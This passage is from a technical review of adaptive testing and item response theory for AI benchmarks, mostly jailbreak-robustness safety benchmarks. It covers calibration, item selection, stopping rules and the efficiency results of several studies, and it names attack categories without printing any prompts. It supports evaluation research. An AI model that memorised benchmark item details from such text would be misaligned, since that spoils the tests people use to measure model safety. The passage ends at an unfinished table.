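A standard error of 0.3 therefore requires total information of 1/0.09, or about 11.1. That takes about 20 attacks like the first one, about 110 like the second, or about 45 drawn at random from a bank with difficulties spread evenly between −3 and 3. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly puts an adaptive test at a third to a half the length of a fixed test with the same precision.

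Since the program looks for items that the model has about an even chance of passing, very robust and very weak models can both pass roughly half of the items they are given. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of tests for an AI agent, warns that the raw pass rate on the chosen questions needn't be close to the rate on the full benchmark. The score of an adaptive test therefore has to be θ. A tester who also wants a pass rate can calculate one by averaging the predicted chance of a pass over every item in the bank.

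### A test of four items

Suppose that a small bank has five attacks. Four of them appear in the table below, and the fifth is a plain harmful request with a = 2 and b = −2. To update θ, the program uses the method in the appendix of Spagliardi and colleagues, which finds the θ that satisfies

−θ + Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ(θ)) = 0.

As before, xⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Each pass raises the estimate and each failure lowers it. The −θ term comes from a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it pulls the estimate toward the average. The prior also adds 1 to the total information, so the standard error starts at 1.

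| Step | Attack chosen | a | b | Information at current θ | Result | New θ | New SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fictional scene | 1.5 | 0 | 0.56 | Pass | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Long conversation | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.55 | Fail | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Encoded request | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.47 | Pass | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 4 | Claimed authority | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Fail | 0.44 | 0.60 |

After the first pass, the equation becomes θ = 1.5 × (1 − P). At θ = 0.49, the chance of a pass, P, is about 0.68, so the right side is 1.5 × 0.32 = 0.48, which matches θ apart from rounding.

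The program picks the long conversation second, at a difficulty of 1.2, even though the claimed-authority attack's difficulty of 0.5 is almost exactly the current estimate. The long conversation is so much steeper that it still provides more than twice as much information. By the fourth step only two attacks are left. The plain request would add just 0.02 to the information, so the program sends the claimed-authority attack, and the standard error barely falls. Getting the standard error down to 0.3 would take about 15 more items as informative as the first.

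### Estimating θ from a few answers

The simplest estimate of θ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value that makes the observed answers most probable. After the first step of this test, that estimate is infinite, because a higher θ always makes a pass more probable. The same happens to any model that has passed every item so far, and a model that has failed every item gets minus infinity. These patterns are common early in a test. A model with an even chance of passing each of its first three items will pass all three or fail all three a quarter of the time.

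A tester can avoid the problem with a temporary rule, such as keeping estimates between −4 and 4, but a prior solves it more neatly. *Customizable Bayesian adaptive testing with Python* (Engicht, Bee and Koch, 2026) describes two Bayesian estimates, both taken from the posterior distribution. This distribution gives the probability of each value of θ given the answers, and is found by multiplying the likelihood by a prior. The Bayes modal estimate, also called maximum a posteriori, is its peak, and the expected a posteriori (EAP) estimate is its mean. After the single pass in the example, the peak is at 0.49 and the mean at 0.53.

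The weighted-likelihood estimate has no explicit prior. It corrects for the bias of maximum likelihood, which tends to make estimates too extreme, and gives 0.73 for the same single pass. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, use it for models that have answered a whole bank, because it behaves well for very strong and very weak models. They use EAP during the adaptive test because, they argue, weighted likelihood can become unstable when the first few answers are all right or all wrong.

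Priors bias ability estimates, especially those of the most robust models. If a model's true θ is 3 and its answers supply information of 11.1, a prior centered on 0 pulls the estimate down to about 2.75. This matters when the reference group consists of older and weaker models. A sensible compromise is to use a prior while choosing items and then calculate the final score without one. *Improving item pool utilization for health professions examinations* (Lim and Han, 2025) does something similar in its simulations, using weighted likelihood during the test and maximum likelihood, limited to between −4 and 4, at the end.

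### When to stop

A fixed-length test gives every model the same number of items, so the amount of testing is known in advance, but precision varies because the item bank suits some models better than others. A precision-based test continues until the standard error falls below a target, so test lengths vary, but every model that reaches the target is measured about equally well. Li and colleagues tried targets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with a minimum of 30 items to avoid stopping too early by chance and a maximum of 500 to end tests that would otherwise never reach the target.

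Laboratories with the same target standard error can stop testing after different numbers of items. Li and colleagues leave the prior out of the standard error, while Spagliardi and colleagues include it. If the target is 0.3 and each item provides 0.5625 units of information, the test stops after 20 items with the first formula and 18 with the second.

Sometimes the tester only needs to know whether a model clears a threshold. *Random Generation of Response Patterns under Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Magis and Raîche, 2012) includes a stopping rule for this kind of classification. Suppose a developer requires a θ of at least 1 before release. If the estimate is 1.9 with a standard error of 0.4, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.7. The whole interval is above 1, so the test can end even though θ is still rather uncertain.

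### Choosing items while θ is still uncertain

Picking the item with the most information at the current estimate treats that estimate as correct, but early in a test it may be off by a whole unit.

Suppose the estimate of θ is 0.5, but θ is equally likely to be −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. Attack X has a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, and attack Y has a = 3 and b = 1.5.

| Attack | Information at θ = −0.5 | At θ = 0.5 | At θ = 1.5 | Average |
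|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Y | 0.02 | 0.41 | 2.25 | 0.89 |

The ordinary rule uses only θ = 0.5 and picks X. A rule that averages over the plausible values picks Y, because Y would be extremely informative if the model were more robust than it seems. *Bayesian item selection in constrained adaptive testing using shadow tests* suggests that Bayesian rules may reduce the bias and overall error of the θ estimate. One of Lim and Han's methods is a simpler version that looks for good items at the current estimate and at half a standard error on either side.

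Another approach is to save the most discriminating items until the ability estimate is more precise. In Lim and Han's simulations, their three new methods drew the first 14 items from the least discriminating third of the bank. These tests averaged 41 to 43 items, compared with 34 for plain maximum information, and were about as accurate, but they used more of the bank.

The choice of rule probably matters only in short tests. Veldkamp and Verschoor cite earlier work in which the rules gave different results only for tests of about ten or fifteen items. Once a model has answered thirty items, the plausible values of θ are so close together that most rules agree.

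If the bank measures two traits, the program must also choose which one to measure next. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* uses a criterion called D-optimality, which favors the item that most reduces the joint uncertainty about all the traits. Suppose the test has gathered information of 8 about direct requests and only 2 about contextual ones. An attack that measures only the second trait is then worth four times as much as an equally steep and well-matched attack that measures only the first.

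### Keeping every kind of attack in the test

A program that chooses items only for their information may fill a test with one type of attack, if that type has the steepest items. *The impacts of computer adaptive testing from a variety of perspectives* describes a similar worry among examiners, that choosing items by ability alone can distort the balance of subjects for some test-takers. The problem is worse if robustness involves more than one trait, because the ranking of models then depends on the mix of attacks, and an unconstrained adaptive test could give each model a different mix.

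Stanford AIMS Lab recommends a written specification that includes a minimum number of items for each category of attack. Choosing the most informative item from whichever category is furthest behind its minimum works for one set of categories, but with several sets it can leave the test unable to meet every minimum. Suppose that two places are left, and the test still needs a cyberattack item, a fraud item and an encoded item. If all the unused encoded items in the bank are about weapons, no pair of items can meet all three requirements.

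The psychometrician Wim van der Linden's shadow-test method avoids this by planning the whole test before every choice. van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, write the problem as a 0–1 program, in which xᵢ is 1 if item i is in the test and 0 if it isn't:

maximize Σ Iᵢ(θ̂)xᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢ = n and l_g ≤ Σ(i in g) xᵢ ≤ u_g for every group g.

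Here θ̂ is the current estimate, n is the length of the test, and l_g and u_g are the smallest and largest numbers of items allowed from group g. The program fixes xᵢ at 1 for the items that the model has already answered and solves for the rest, which produces a complete test that meets every rule. It sends the model the most informative unanswered item in that test, returns the others to the bank, and solves the problem again after the next answer. According to *A Shadow-Test Approach to Adaptive Item Calibration*, the planned test is called a shadow test because the model is never given the rest of it.

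Once the method finds a valid shadow test, it can always find one at the next step. Only the estimate of θ changes between steps, so the previous shadow test, which contains the item just sent, still meets all the rules. If no valid test exists at the start, the tester needs to add items to the bank or loosen the rules.

Suppose a test of four attacks must include at least two about fraud and two about weapons. The fraud items have information of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the weapons items have 0.3 and 0.2. Without this rule, the program would plan a test of all four fraud items, with total information of 2.0. With the rule, the best plan uses two fraud items and both weapons items, which lowers the total to 1.6 and makes the standard error about 12% larger.

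The loss of efficiency can be much smaller in a large bank. Van der Linden and Reese (1998), in *A model for optimal constrained adaptive testing*, simulated tests from 753 items of the American Law School Admission Test with 433 constraints and found no loss of efficiency at realistic test lengths. But that bank belonged to a professional examination program, whereas a safety bank might have 50 good fraud items and only three good weapons items. A rule that requires eight weapons items would then make the test much less efficient.

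The same constraints can prevent a model from getting two of the near-copies discussed earlier, by grouping all the translations and rewordings of one harmful goal and allowing at most one item from the group. For simple limits on categories, a full 0–1 program may be unnecessary. *Adaptive item selection under matroid constraints* (Bengs, Brefeld and Kroehne, 2018) shows that such limits have a mathematical structure that other optimization methods can exploit.

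A tester who uses a precision-based stopping rule has to make sure the test covers every subject before it stops. Lim and Han plan to start with 32 items, including at least eight from each of four subjects. The program checks the standard error only after those 32, and the plan then allows up to 48.

### A bank without hard attacks

Adaptive selection can't make up for a lack of items at the right difficulty. Suppose the hardest attacks in a bank have b = 1 and a = 1.5. For a model at θ = 4, each provides information of about 0.024, so reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take more than 450 of them. In Lim and Han's simulations, nearly every test-taker beyond about 2 units from the average reached the 48-item maximum without meeting the precision target, under every selection method.

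Safety benchmarks are prone to this because most models pass most of the items. Spagliardi and colleagues found that 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts in Anthropic's red-teaming set. The fitted θ values for those 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The researchers present this spread as an advantage of IRT, which separates models with similar raw scores.

Some of that separation is real, but estimates at the top of the range are imprecise. When P is close to 1, the information a²P(1 − P) is close to a²(1 − P), so the total is roughly a² times the expected number of failures. A model with a safety score of 0.999 on this set failed one prompt in 1,000. If a is 1.5 throughout, the total information is about 2.25 and the standard error about 0.67, even after all 1,000 prompts. A model with a score of 0.957 failed 43 prompts, and its standard error is about 0.1.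 These two models clearly differ, but the test can't distinguish a model with one failure from a model with two.

In this situation it is more honest to report a lower limit than an estimate. If a model passes all 50 attacks with a = 1.5 and b = 1, we can be 95% confident that its chance of passing each one is at least 94%, which puts θ at 2.9 or higher. To learn more, the tester has to add harder attacks, but a small reference group gives the least accurate calibration for those.

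### Items whose discrimination is overestimated

Selecting items by maximum information also favors those whose discrimination was overestimated by chance, a problem psychometricians call capitalization on chance. The same problem caused the losses in the earlier split-half test.

Veldkamp and Verschoor describe an example with 100 simulated items that were identical, but whose estimated parameters differed slightly because of estimation error. A program picked the ten that appeared most informative at θ = 0, and their apparent total information was 20% too high.

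Olea, Barrada and colleagues (2012), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured the effect in full adaptive tests. They simulated item banks modeled on an English grammar test, calibrated them on 500 or 1,000 simulated people, and compared adaptive tests with tests of the same length whose items were chosen at random. In the random tests, about half of the items had an overestimated discrimination, as expected. In adaptive tests from the larger bank of 788 items, calibrated on 500 people, the share was above 90% for some values of θ. For test-takers with θ between −1 and 2, the estimated information was about 30% too high, and in places almost 40%. With 1,000 people, it was 12% to 24% too high.

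This hardly worsened the estimates of θ, but it made the reported standard error too small. If a program overstates the information by 40% and stops at a reported standard error of 0.3, the true figure is about 0.35. The test has stopped too early, and the tester can't tell this from the output. The error is likely to be larger in tests of language models, because their reference groups are much smaller. If every item in a test kept only 68% of its estimated discrimination, as the steepest AdvBench items did on average even with priors, a reported standard error of 0.3 would really be about 0.44.

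One remedy is to ignore discrimination and pick the item whose difficulty is closest to the estimate of θ. Olea and colleagues found that this almost removed the overstatement but made the estimate considerably less accurate. They preferred a progressive method, which chooses nearly at random at first and gives more weight to information as the test goes on. This method reduced the overstatement without losing accuracy, though the program still chose too many overestimated items.

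Veldkamp and Verschoor tried lowering each item's information to allow for its uncertainty, with the largest reductions for the items that looked best. In one simulation, the adjustment brought the error in θ closer to what a tester would get with perfectly known items. In another, with 20-item tests, the average error was slightly higher with the adjustment (0.82) than without it (0.80).

Olea and colleagues also describe an earlier proposal to calibrate the bank twice, on separate groups. One calibration provides the values for choosing items, and the other provides the values for calculating θ and its standard error. An item that looked steep by chance in the first group is then no more likely than any other to look steep in the second. With 192 language models, though, each group would have only 96, so both sets of values would be noisier.

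## What item response analyses of AI benchmarks have found

Researchers have tried short and adaptive tests on real language models, first with benchmarks of ordinary ability and in 2026 with safety benchmarks too. Several studies report cutting a benchmark by 97% or more, but a random sample of the same size saves just as much, so it is more useful to compare chosen items with the same number of random ones. Chosen items usually do better in very short tests, but the advantage often disappears after a few dozen items.

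### From language tasks to leaderboards

*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this work to 2016, when Lalor, Wu and Yu used IRT to build an evaluation scale for language-processing systems. In 2019 the same three researchers showed that groups of AI models could replace people in supplying the answers for calibration. In 2021 Rodriguez and colleagues applied IRT to leaderboards (public tables that rank models by benchmark score). Spagliardi and colleagues cite that work as finding that fewer than 10% of a benchmark's items determine most of the ranking.

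Two projects from 2024, tinyBenchmarks and metabench, used IRT to shrink popular benchmarks to a fixed subset of 1–3% of their items. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) replaced the fixed subset with an adaptive test, based on the two-parameter model, that picks items separately for each language model. According to Li and colleagues, it calibrates on 102 models, gives every model the same number of items, and focuses on models still in training. Adaptive selection suits these models because the items that are informative about a model change as it improves.

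### 41 questions instead of 5,600

Li and colleagues worked on a much larger scale with ATLAS, a system for testing models that have finished training. From a public leaderboard, they took models' answers to five benchmarks: WinoGrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), HellaSwag (predicting what happens next), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and ARC (science). For each benchmark, they calibrated a three-parameter item response model on the answers of between 3,467 and 4,680 language models and tested the method on 386 to 521 others.

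Before calibrating, they dropped items that more than 95% of the models answered correctly and items that barely correlated with the models' total scores. This left 5,600 items for HellaSwag. The adaptive test then ran until the standard error of θ fell to 0.1, which took an average of 41 items on HellaSwag.

The table compares this version of ATLAS with a random sample of 100 items. Errors in θ are average distances from the estimate based on all items. Errors in accuracy are average distances, in percentage points, from the model's accuracy on all items.

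| Benchmark | Items in bank | Items used by ATLAS | Error in θ, ATLAS | Error in θ, 100 random items | Error in accuracy, ATLAS | Error in accuracy, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
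| ARC | 839 | 89 | 0.084 | 0.183 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

ATLAS estimated θ at least as well as the random sample on every benchmark, with fewer items, but the random sample estimated accuracy better on three of the five. ATLAS estimates accuracy by counting the answers it has and using the fitted curves to predict the rest. On GSM8K, using 70 items instead of 31 reduced its error only from 4.2 points to 3.9, so most of that error probably comes from the curves and not from having too few answers.

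If errors are normally distributed, a standard error of 0.1 should produce an average error of about 0.08. The HellaSwag error is about twice that, but much of the excess arises because the full-bank values use weighted likelihood and the short tests use EAP. When Li and colleagues used EAP for both, the HellaSwag error fell to 0.087. On WinoGrande and GSM8K it stayed near 0.14, so those tests may be less precise than they appear. Overestimated item discrimination and tests that reached the 500-item limit before they were precise enough could both explain this.

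### Whether θ ranks models better than accuracy

In the same study, θ and accuracy correlated at 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.96 on HellaSwag. Ranking by θ instead of accuracy moved 23% of the models by more than ten places on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag, though ten places is a small move in a list of more than 3,000.

Some models with the same accuracy had clearly different θ values. Two models that answered 83.3% of the WinoGrande items correctly had θ values of 1.2 and 0.6, and the one with the higher θ had done better on the harder items. Li and colleagues argue that success on hard items is stronger evidence of ability.

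The mathematics gives a different reason. When two language models have answered the same items, the two-parameter estimate of θ depends on their answers only through

Σ aⱼxⱼ,

the sum of the discriminations of the items each model passed. Difficulty doesn't appear in this sum. A model that passes a hard item and fails an easy one gets the same θ as a model that does the reverse, if both items are equally steep. The guessing floor in the three-parameter model even lowers the credit for passing items far above a model's level, since those passes could be luck. The hard WinoGrande items counted for more because they also had higher discrimination, as Li and colleagues mention. In a robustness test, likewise, resisting a sophisticated attack earns no extra credit unless that attack is also a steep item.

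Li and colleagues found better evidence for θ by checking whether its rankings held up on other items. When they split each benchmark in half at random, rankings by θ agreed slightly more closely between the halves than rankings by accuracy did. The largest difference was on WinoGrande, where the correlations were 0.981 for θ and 0.943 for accuracy. Between GSM8K and a separate test of elementary mathematics, rankings by θ correlated at 0.738 and rankings by accuracy at 0.504. Between tests of college and high school chemistry, the correlations were 0.904 and 0.439. The improvements between tests are large, but they cover only two pairs of tests.

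Li and colleagues checked how well the IRT models fit, which they say the earlier compression studies did not report. The RMSEA for ATLAS was between 0.044 and 0.069, which is good or acceptable by the usual standards. For metabench it ranged from 0.042 to 0.139, with a poor fit on TruthfulQA. For tinyBenchmarks it was between 364 and 647. RMSEA rarely exceeds 1, so the calculation probably failed. Li and colleagues attribute these values to the tinyBenchmarks calibration, which estimates up to 15 traits from only 395 models.

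Most practical uses of a calibrated bank involve models released after its calibration. Li and colleagues therefore calibrated the ARC items on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error in θ rose from 0.084 to 0.126 under the strictest stopping rule. Leaving out the entire Mixtral family during calibration raised it only to 0.091. The item values carried over fairly well, but these were ordinary science questions. Item values for attacks may become outdated faster, because developers train new models to resist known attacks.

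### Benchmarks that are too easy for the best models

In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) used IRT to examine 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They fit the four-parameter model, which includes a guessing floor and a ceiling, by training two neural networks together, one for the language models and one for the items.

Few items had a difficulty above 1, while the best models had θ values above 3. A model at θ = 3 passes an item with b = 1 and a = 1 about 88% of the time before allowing for guessing, so even the hardest items did little to separate the strongest models. Some items also had unusually high guessing floors, which Zhou and colleagues take as a possible sign that the answers were in the models' training data. Low ceilings were common in two science benchmarks, where the questions may be ambiguous.

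The researchers then ranked strong models using the 1,000 items with the most Fisher information and compared the result with rankings based on human preferences. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.905 for these items and 0.238 for the full set. These values fit a comparison of only seven models, in which the chosen items would order one of the 21 pairs differently from the human-preference ranking and the full set would order eight differently.

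These results are suggestive, but the analysis used only 12 language models. Twelve pass-or-fail results are too few to estimate an item's four values precisely, and even thirty test-takers were too few in the simulations described earlier. Zhou and colleagues report similar item values when they refit the method on part of the items, but every refit uses the same 12 models. The finding that benchmarks lack hard items is more credible than any single item's values, because it also follows from the models' high scores.

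A shortage of hard items also affected a study with far better calibration. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* describes a medical knowledge test with 2,815 private multiple-choice questions, calibrated on more than 40,000 Chinese medical students. The researchers gave 38 language models both the full bank and an adaptive test that stopped at a standard error of about 0.3. The adaptive test used 37 questions on average and cut average testing time from almost seven hours to about eight minutes. Its θ estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank.

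The hardest question in this bank had a difficulty of 1.44, below the strongest model's ability (o1, θ = 2.25). As a result, o1 needed 73 questions to reach the required precision, while some weaker models needed only 23.

A random test of the same length had a root mean square error of 0.174, compared with 0.150 for the adaptive test. In the study's simulations, reaching a standard error of 0.316 took 58 adaptive questions or 89 random ones, so adaptive selection saved about a third of the questions. Random selection alone would have achieved most of the reported 98% reduction from the full 2,815 questions.

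The study also reports that the adaptive test put all 38 models in the same order as the full bank. This is hard to believe, because five of the models had full-bank values between 0.93 and 0.98, much closer together than the standard error of the adaptive estimates. If those five were effectively tied, an adaptive test would put them in the same order as the full bank only about once in 120 tries, and there were also other close groups.

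### Adaptive tests on six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues applied the method from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* to six safety benchmarks. They took results for four of them from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety evaluations, and ran the other two, SafetyBench and WMDP, on 29 models for about $100. They counted a response as safe only if the judge put it in the highest safety category, and as unsafe otherwise.

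For each benchmark, they repeatedly set aside ten models at random, calibrated the items on the others, and tested the ten. They measured agreement as the rank correlation between the models' θ on the short test and their pass rates on the full benchmark. The table shows the shortest adaptive test that reached an agreement of 0.90, and the agreement reached by a random test of the same length, scored by raw pass rate.

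| Benchmark | Items | Models | Adaptive test length | Agreement, adaptive | Agreement, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 77 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 29 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

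A short test with a rank correlation of 0.90 can separate strong models from weak ones, but it can't be trusted to order models with adjacent ranks. If a short test of ten models swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on, the rank correlation would still be 0.94.

On AIR-Bench, six adaptively chosen prompts replaced 5,694. But a random test of 38 prompts reached 0.93, compared with 0.94 for an adaptive test of the same length. Adaptive selection therefore saved at most 32 prompts per model, because the benchmark had so many redundant items that almost any small sample was enough. The adaptive test kept its advantage longer on Anthropic Red Team, up to about 260 prompts.

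On HarmBench, selecting items at random did as well as selecting them adaptively. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest that the models differ too little there for the choice of items to matter.

Adaptive testing failed most clearly on SafetyBench. At 19 items, its agreement was about 0.71, against 0.46 for random selection. But random selection reached 0.90 at around 556 items, and the adaptive test still hadn't reached that level at 3,000. Calibration is one likely cause, because setting aside ten of the 29 models left 19 to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of more than 11,000 items. Many of the items that looked most discriminating probably did so only by chance. SafetyBench also covers seven categories of safety question, and the most discriminating items may not represent all of them.

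### Predicting when adaptive selection will help

Spagliardi and colleagues propose checking how much discrimination varies across items before building an adaptive test. They measure this with the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the discriminations divided by their mean. An item's information depends on the square of its discrimination, so a few highly discriminating items can provide far more information than the rest.

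Suppose that nine in ten items have a = 0.75 and one in ten has a = 3.25. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the CV is 0.75. If all items are equally well matched to the model, a steep item provides nearly seven times as much information as the average item in the bank. If every item has a = 1 instead, the CV is 0, and the program can gain only by matching difficulty.

The CV was 0.97 for WMDP, 0.93 for SafetyBench, 0.92 for AIR-Bench, 0.69 for Anthropic Red Team, 0.61 for HarmBench and 0.46 for SimpleSafetyTests. The prediction works for AIR-Bench, but not for SimpleSafetyTests, which had the lowest CV and one of the largest gains, or for HarmBench, which had a moderate CV and no gain. WMDP had the highest CV but only a small gain. Spagliardi and colleagues call the measure a rule of thumb and acknowledge that SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench are exceptions.

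With six benchmarks and this many exceptions, the CV isn't yet much use for deciding whether to build an adaptive test. It is also hard to measure, and the two highest values come from the benchmarks with only 29 models, where errors in the estimated discriminations could affect the spread. Comparing adaptive with random item selection on held-out models is more reliable and needs no extra data.

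### Ten items from a safety benchmark

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how well a short test could predict a model's full score on each of their eight benchmarks. They calibrated on 75% of the models and tested the rest, repeating this over 20 random splits. For comparison, they also drew 100 random sets of items at each test length and converted the results to full scores in the same way.

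About ten adaptively chosen items predicted scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The predicted scores had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full scores. Ten items are 1–3% of these benchmarks, so the reported reduction in items is 97–99%.

With 25 items, the advantage of adaptive over random selection shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

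Adaptive selection kept its advantage at greater test lengths when the target was an average over all eight benchmarks, with the over-refusal score reversed as described earlier. With 25 items, its error was 22% lower than that of a random test, which needed about 55 items to reach the same error. Beyond 100 items there was no clear difference. Adaptive selection may help more with an average over several benchmarks because the item bank is larger and more varied.

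### Why random samples catch up

Both safety studies found that random selection improves faster than adaptive selection as the test gets longer. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that an adaptive test uses up the few very steep items first and then must use ordinary ones, while a longer random sample includes more of the steep items by chance.

The choice of target probably matters too. These studies judge a short test by how well it reproduces the full benchmark's pass rate or the ranking of models based on that rate. The pass rate on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the full pass rate, so its error keeps shrinking as the sample grows. For a model that passes 80% of a large benchmark, the standard error is 8 percentage points with 25 items, 4 with 100 and 2 with 400.

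An adaptive test has a second source of error, because the fitted curves are never exactly right. Suppose errors in the curves shift a model's predicted pass rate by 4 points. Below 100 items, the adaptive test may still be more accurate than a random sample, because a sample that small is so noisy. Above 100 items, the random sample is more accurate, and adding adaptive items may not help much. The GSM8K results from ATLAS fit this pattern, and the curves for SafetyBench were probably much less accurate.

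This comparison is somewhat biased against θ, because a full benchmark's pass rate is a crude measure that gives steep and flat items equal weight. ATLAS did better when the target was θ. But a tester who can run a hundred prompts and only wants to predict a model's score on a particular set of attacks may not need IRT.

### Fixed short tests and adaptive ones

A tester can also calibrate a bank once, choose a short list of good items, and give the same list to every model. This avoids waiting for a judge between prompts and is easier to explain, but the items will suit some models better than others.

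Spagliardi and colleagues tried several ways of building such a list. The simplest picks the items with the highest total Fisher information across all the calibration models. On Anthropic Red Team, a 51-item list built this way had an agreement of only 0.68, worse than a random list. An item can have a high total because it is very informative about models that the test already measures well.

A better method adds one item at a time, always choosing the one that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. This favors items that improve the estimates for poorly measured models. It raised the agreement to 0.87, close to the adaptive test's 0.91. On AIR-Bench, six fixed items reached 0.88, against 0.91 for six adaptive ones. On HarmBench, a fixed list built without IRT, from clusters of items that the models answered similarly, beat the adaptive test with an agreement of 0.94.

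Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-item test for each of three traits. The tests ranked held-out models with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Tests of 25 random items reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection made a large difference only for truthfulness. Combining the traits in one test, with 25 items spread over all eight benchmarks, lowered the rank correlation for TruthfulQA from 0.73 to 0.60.

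The main risk of a fixed list is that it may not suit new kinds of model. Balkır and colleagues tested this with tasks such as summarization and translation, where a scoring program or a judge gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. Their IRT model replaces the chance of a pass with an expected score μ, which depends on θ and b in the same way. Actual scores vary around it with variance

kμ(1 − μ), where k = 1/a².

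When k is 1, a score is as noisy as a pass/fail result. The average a in the data was 3.17, so k was about 0.1 and each score carried roughly ten times as much information as a pass/fail result. A safety test with graded judgments could benefit in the same way if the judge were consistent enough.

Their adaptive test ranks a small group of models and stops testing a pair once the order is clear. Two models with standard errors of 0.2 need to be about 0.55 apart to be ordered with 95% confidence. Pairs that remain closer than that when the budget runs out count as ties, whereas a complete ranking would order them without enough evidence. Of the orders the test reported, 99% were right, but it reported 51% of pairs as ties, compared with 26% when using the full data.

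With 2% of the items, the average Kendall's τ for groups of four models was 0.75 for the adaptive test, 0.71 for a fixed list and 0.62 for random items. Balkır and colleagues then held out three models from families absent from the calibration. The fixed list ranked them perfectly on five of the nine combinations of task and scoring method, but got most of the order backward on the two that used TruthfulQA. The adaptive test did much better on those two and had the higher average, 0.76 against 0.63. Three models are very few, but a tester using a fixed list would get no warning that it had ranked new models backward.

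A fixed list is probably good enough for routine checks on new versions of one model, and the results are easy to compare. An adaptive test makes more sense when the models differ widely in robustness or come from unfamiliar families.

### Models that pass almost everything

IRT is supposed to be especially useful when many models have nearly perfect scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 such models spanned almost five units of θ. Spagliardi and colleagues report that θ also varied widely among the 19 models with pass rates of at least 95% on HarmBench.

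Much of this spread comes from the shape of the scale. When a model is far above an item's difficulty, its chance of failing is approximately exp(−a(θ − b)). If the items have similar discriminations, cutting the number of failures by a factor of r therefore raises θ by about

ln(r)/a.

On Anthropic Red Team, models with 43 failures and 1 failure were nearly five units apart on θ, which implies a typical discrimination (a) of about 0.8. At that slope, going from two failures to one raises θ by about 0.9, and a single changed answer or a single mistake by the judge can cause that shift.

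On all six benchmarks, θ and the pass rate ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97, so θ adds little new information about these models. It mostly stretches the top of the scale, where differences in the pass rate look tiny. Reporting the number of failures on a logarithmic scale could have a similar effect. A ranking of the top few models by θ needs standard errors, and Spagliardi and colleagues don't report any for these values.

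AIR-Bench, SafetyBench and WMDP had no models above 95%, so they avoid this problem for now.

### The cost of calibration

The reported savings don't include the evaluations needed to calibrate the items. Balkır and colleagues ran 17 models at four temperature settings on every item, the equivalent of 68 full evaluations. Each later adaptive test saves 98% of a full evaluation, so it takes about 70 tests (68/0.98) to save as much computation as the calibration used. They note that a laboratory can easily run that many while developing a single model, since each training checkpoint counts as one.

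That calculation assumes the laboratory would otherwise run the full benchmark every time. If a random sample would be enough, adaptive selection saves much less. The AIR-Bench calibration data contain about 467,000 responses, and adaptive selection saves at most 32 prompts per model compared with a random sample of similar quality. The laboratory would have to test more than 14,000 models before it saved as many prompts as the calibration used.

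Calibration cost the researchers almost nothing in this case because HELM Safety had already collected the responses. Calibrating a new set of attacks from scratch is worthwhile only if many people will reuse it, each response is expensive to judge, or the tester needs comparable scores from different sets of attacks. Spagliardi and colleagues similarly recommend using IRT for repeated or expensive evaluations, and running the whole benchmark when it is small or the evaluation is a one-off.

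### What the safety benchmarks measure

A short test that reproduces a benchmark's ranking also reproduces the benchmark's faults. For example, WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon, and Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct answer as unsafe. A model can therefore get a high θ by knowing little biology, so the benchmark doesn't measure robustness. Seventy-eight well-chosen questions measure the same ignorance nearly as well as all 1,273.

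Evidence that a benchmark score measures what it is meant to measure has to come from outside the benchmark. In the medical study, the adaptive scores of the 34 models still available correlated at about 0.83 with their scores on 141 open-ended medical questions. For such evidence, Li and colleagues compared related tests, and Zhou and colleagues used human preferences. Neither of the two safety studies compares its short-test scores with how models behave in real use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that recovering a benchmark's score with fewer items doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

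The safety benchmarks also contain few real attacks. The table groups them according to the descriptions in the two studies.

| Kind of item | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
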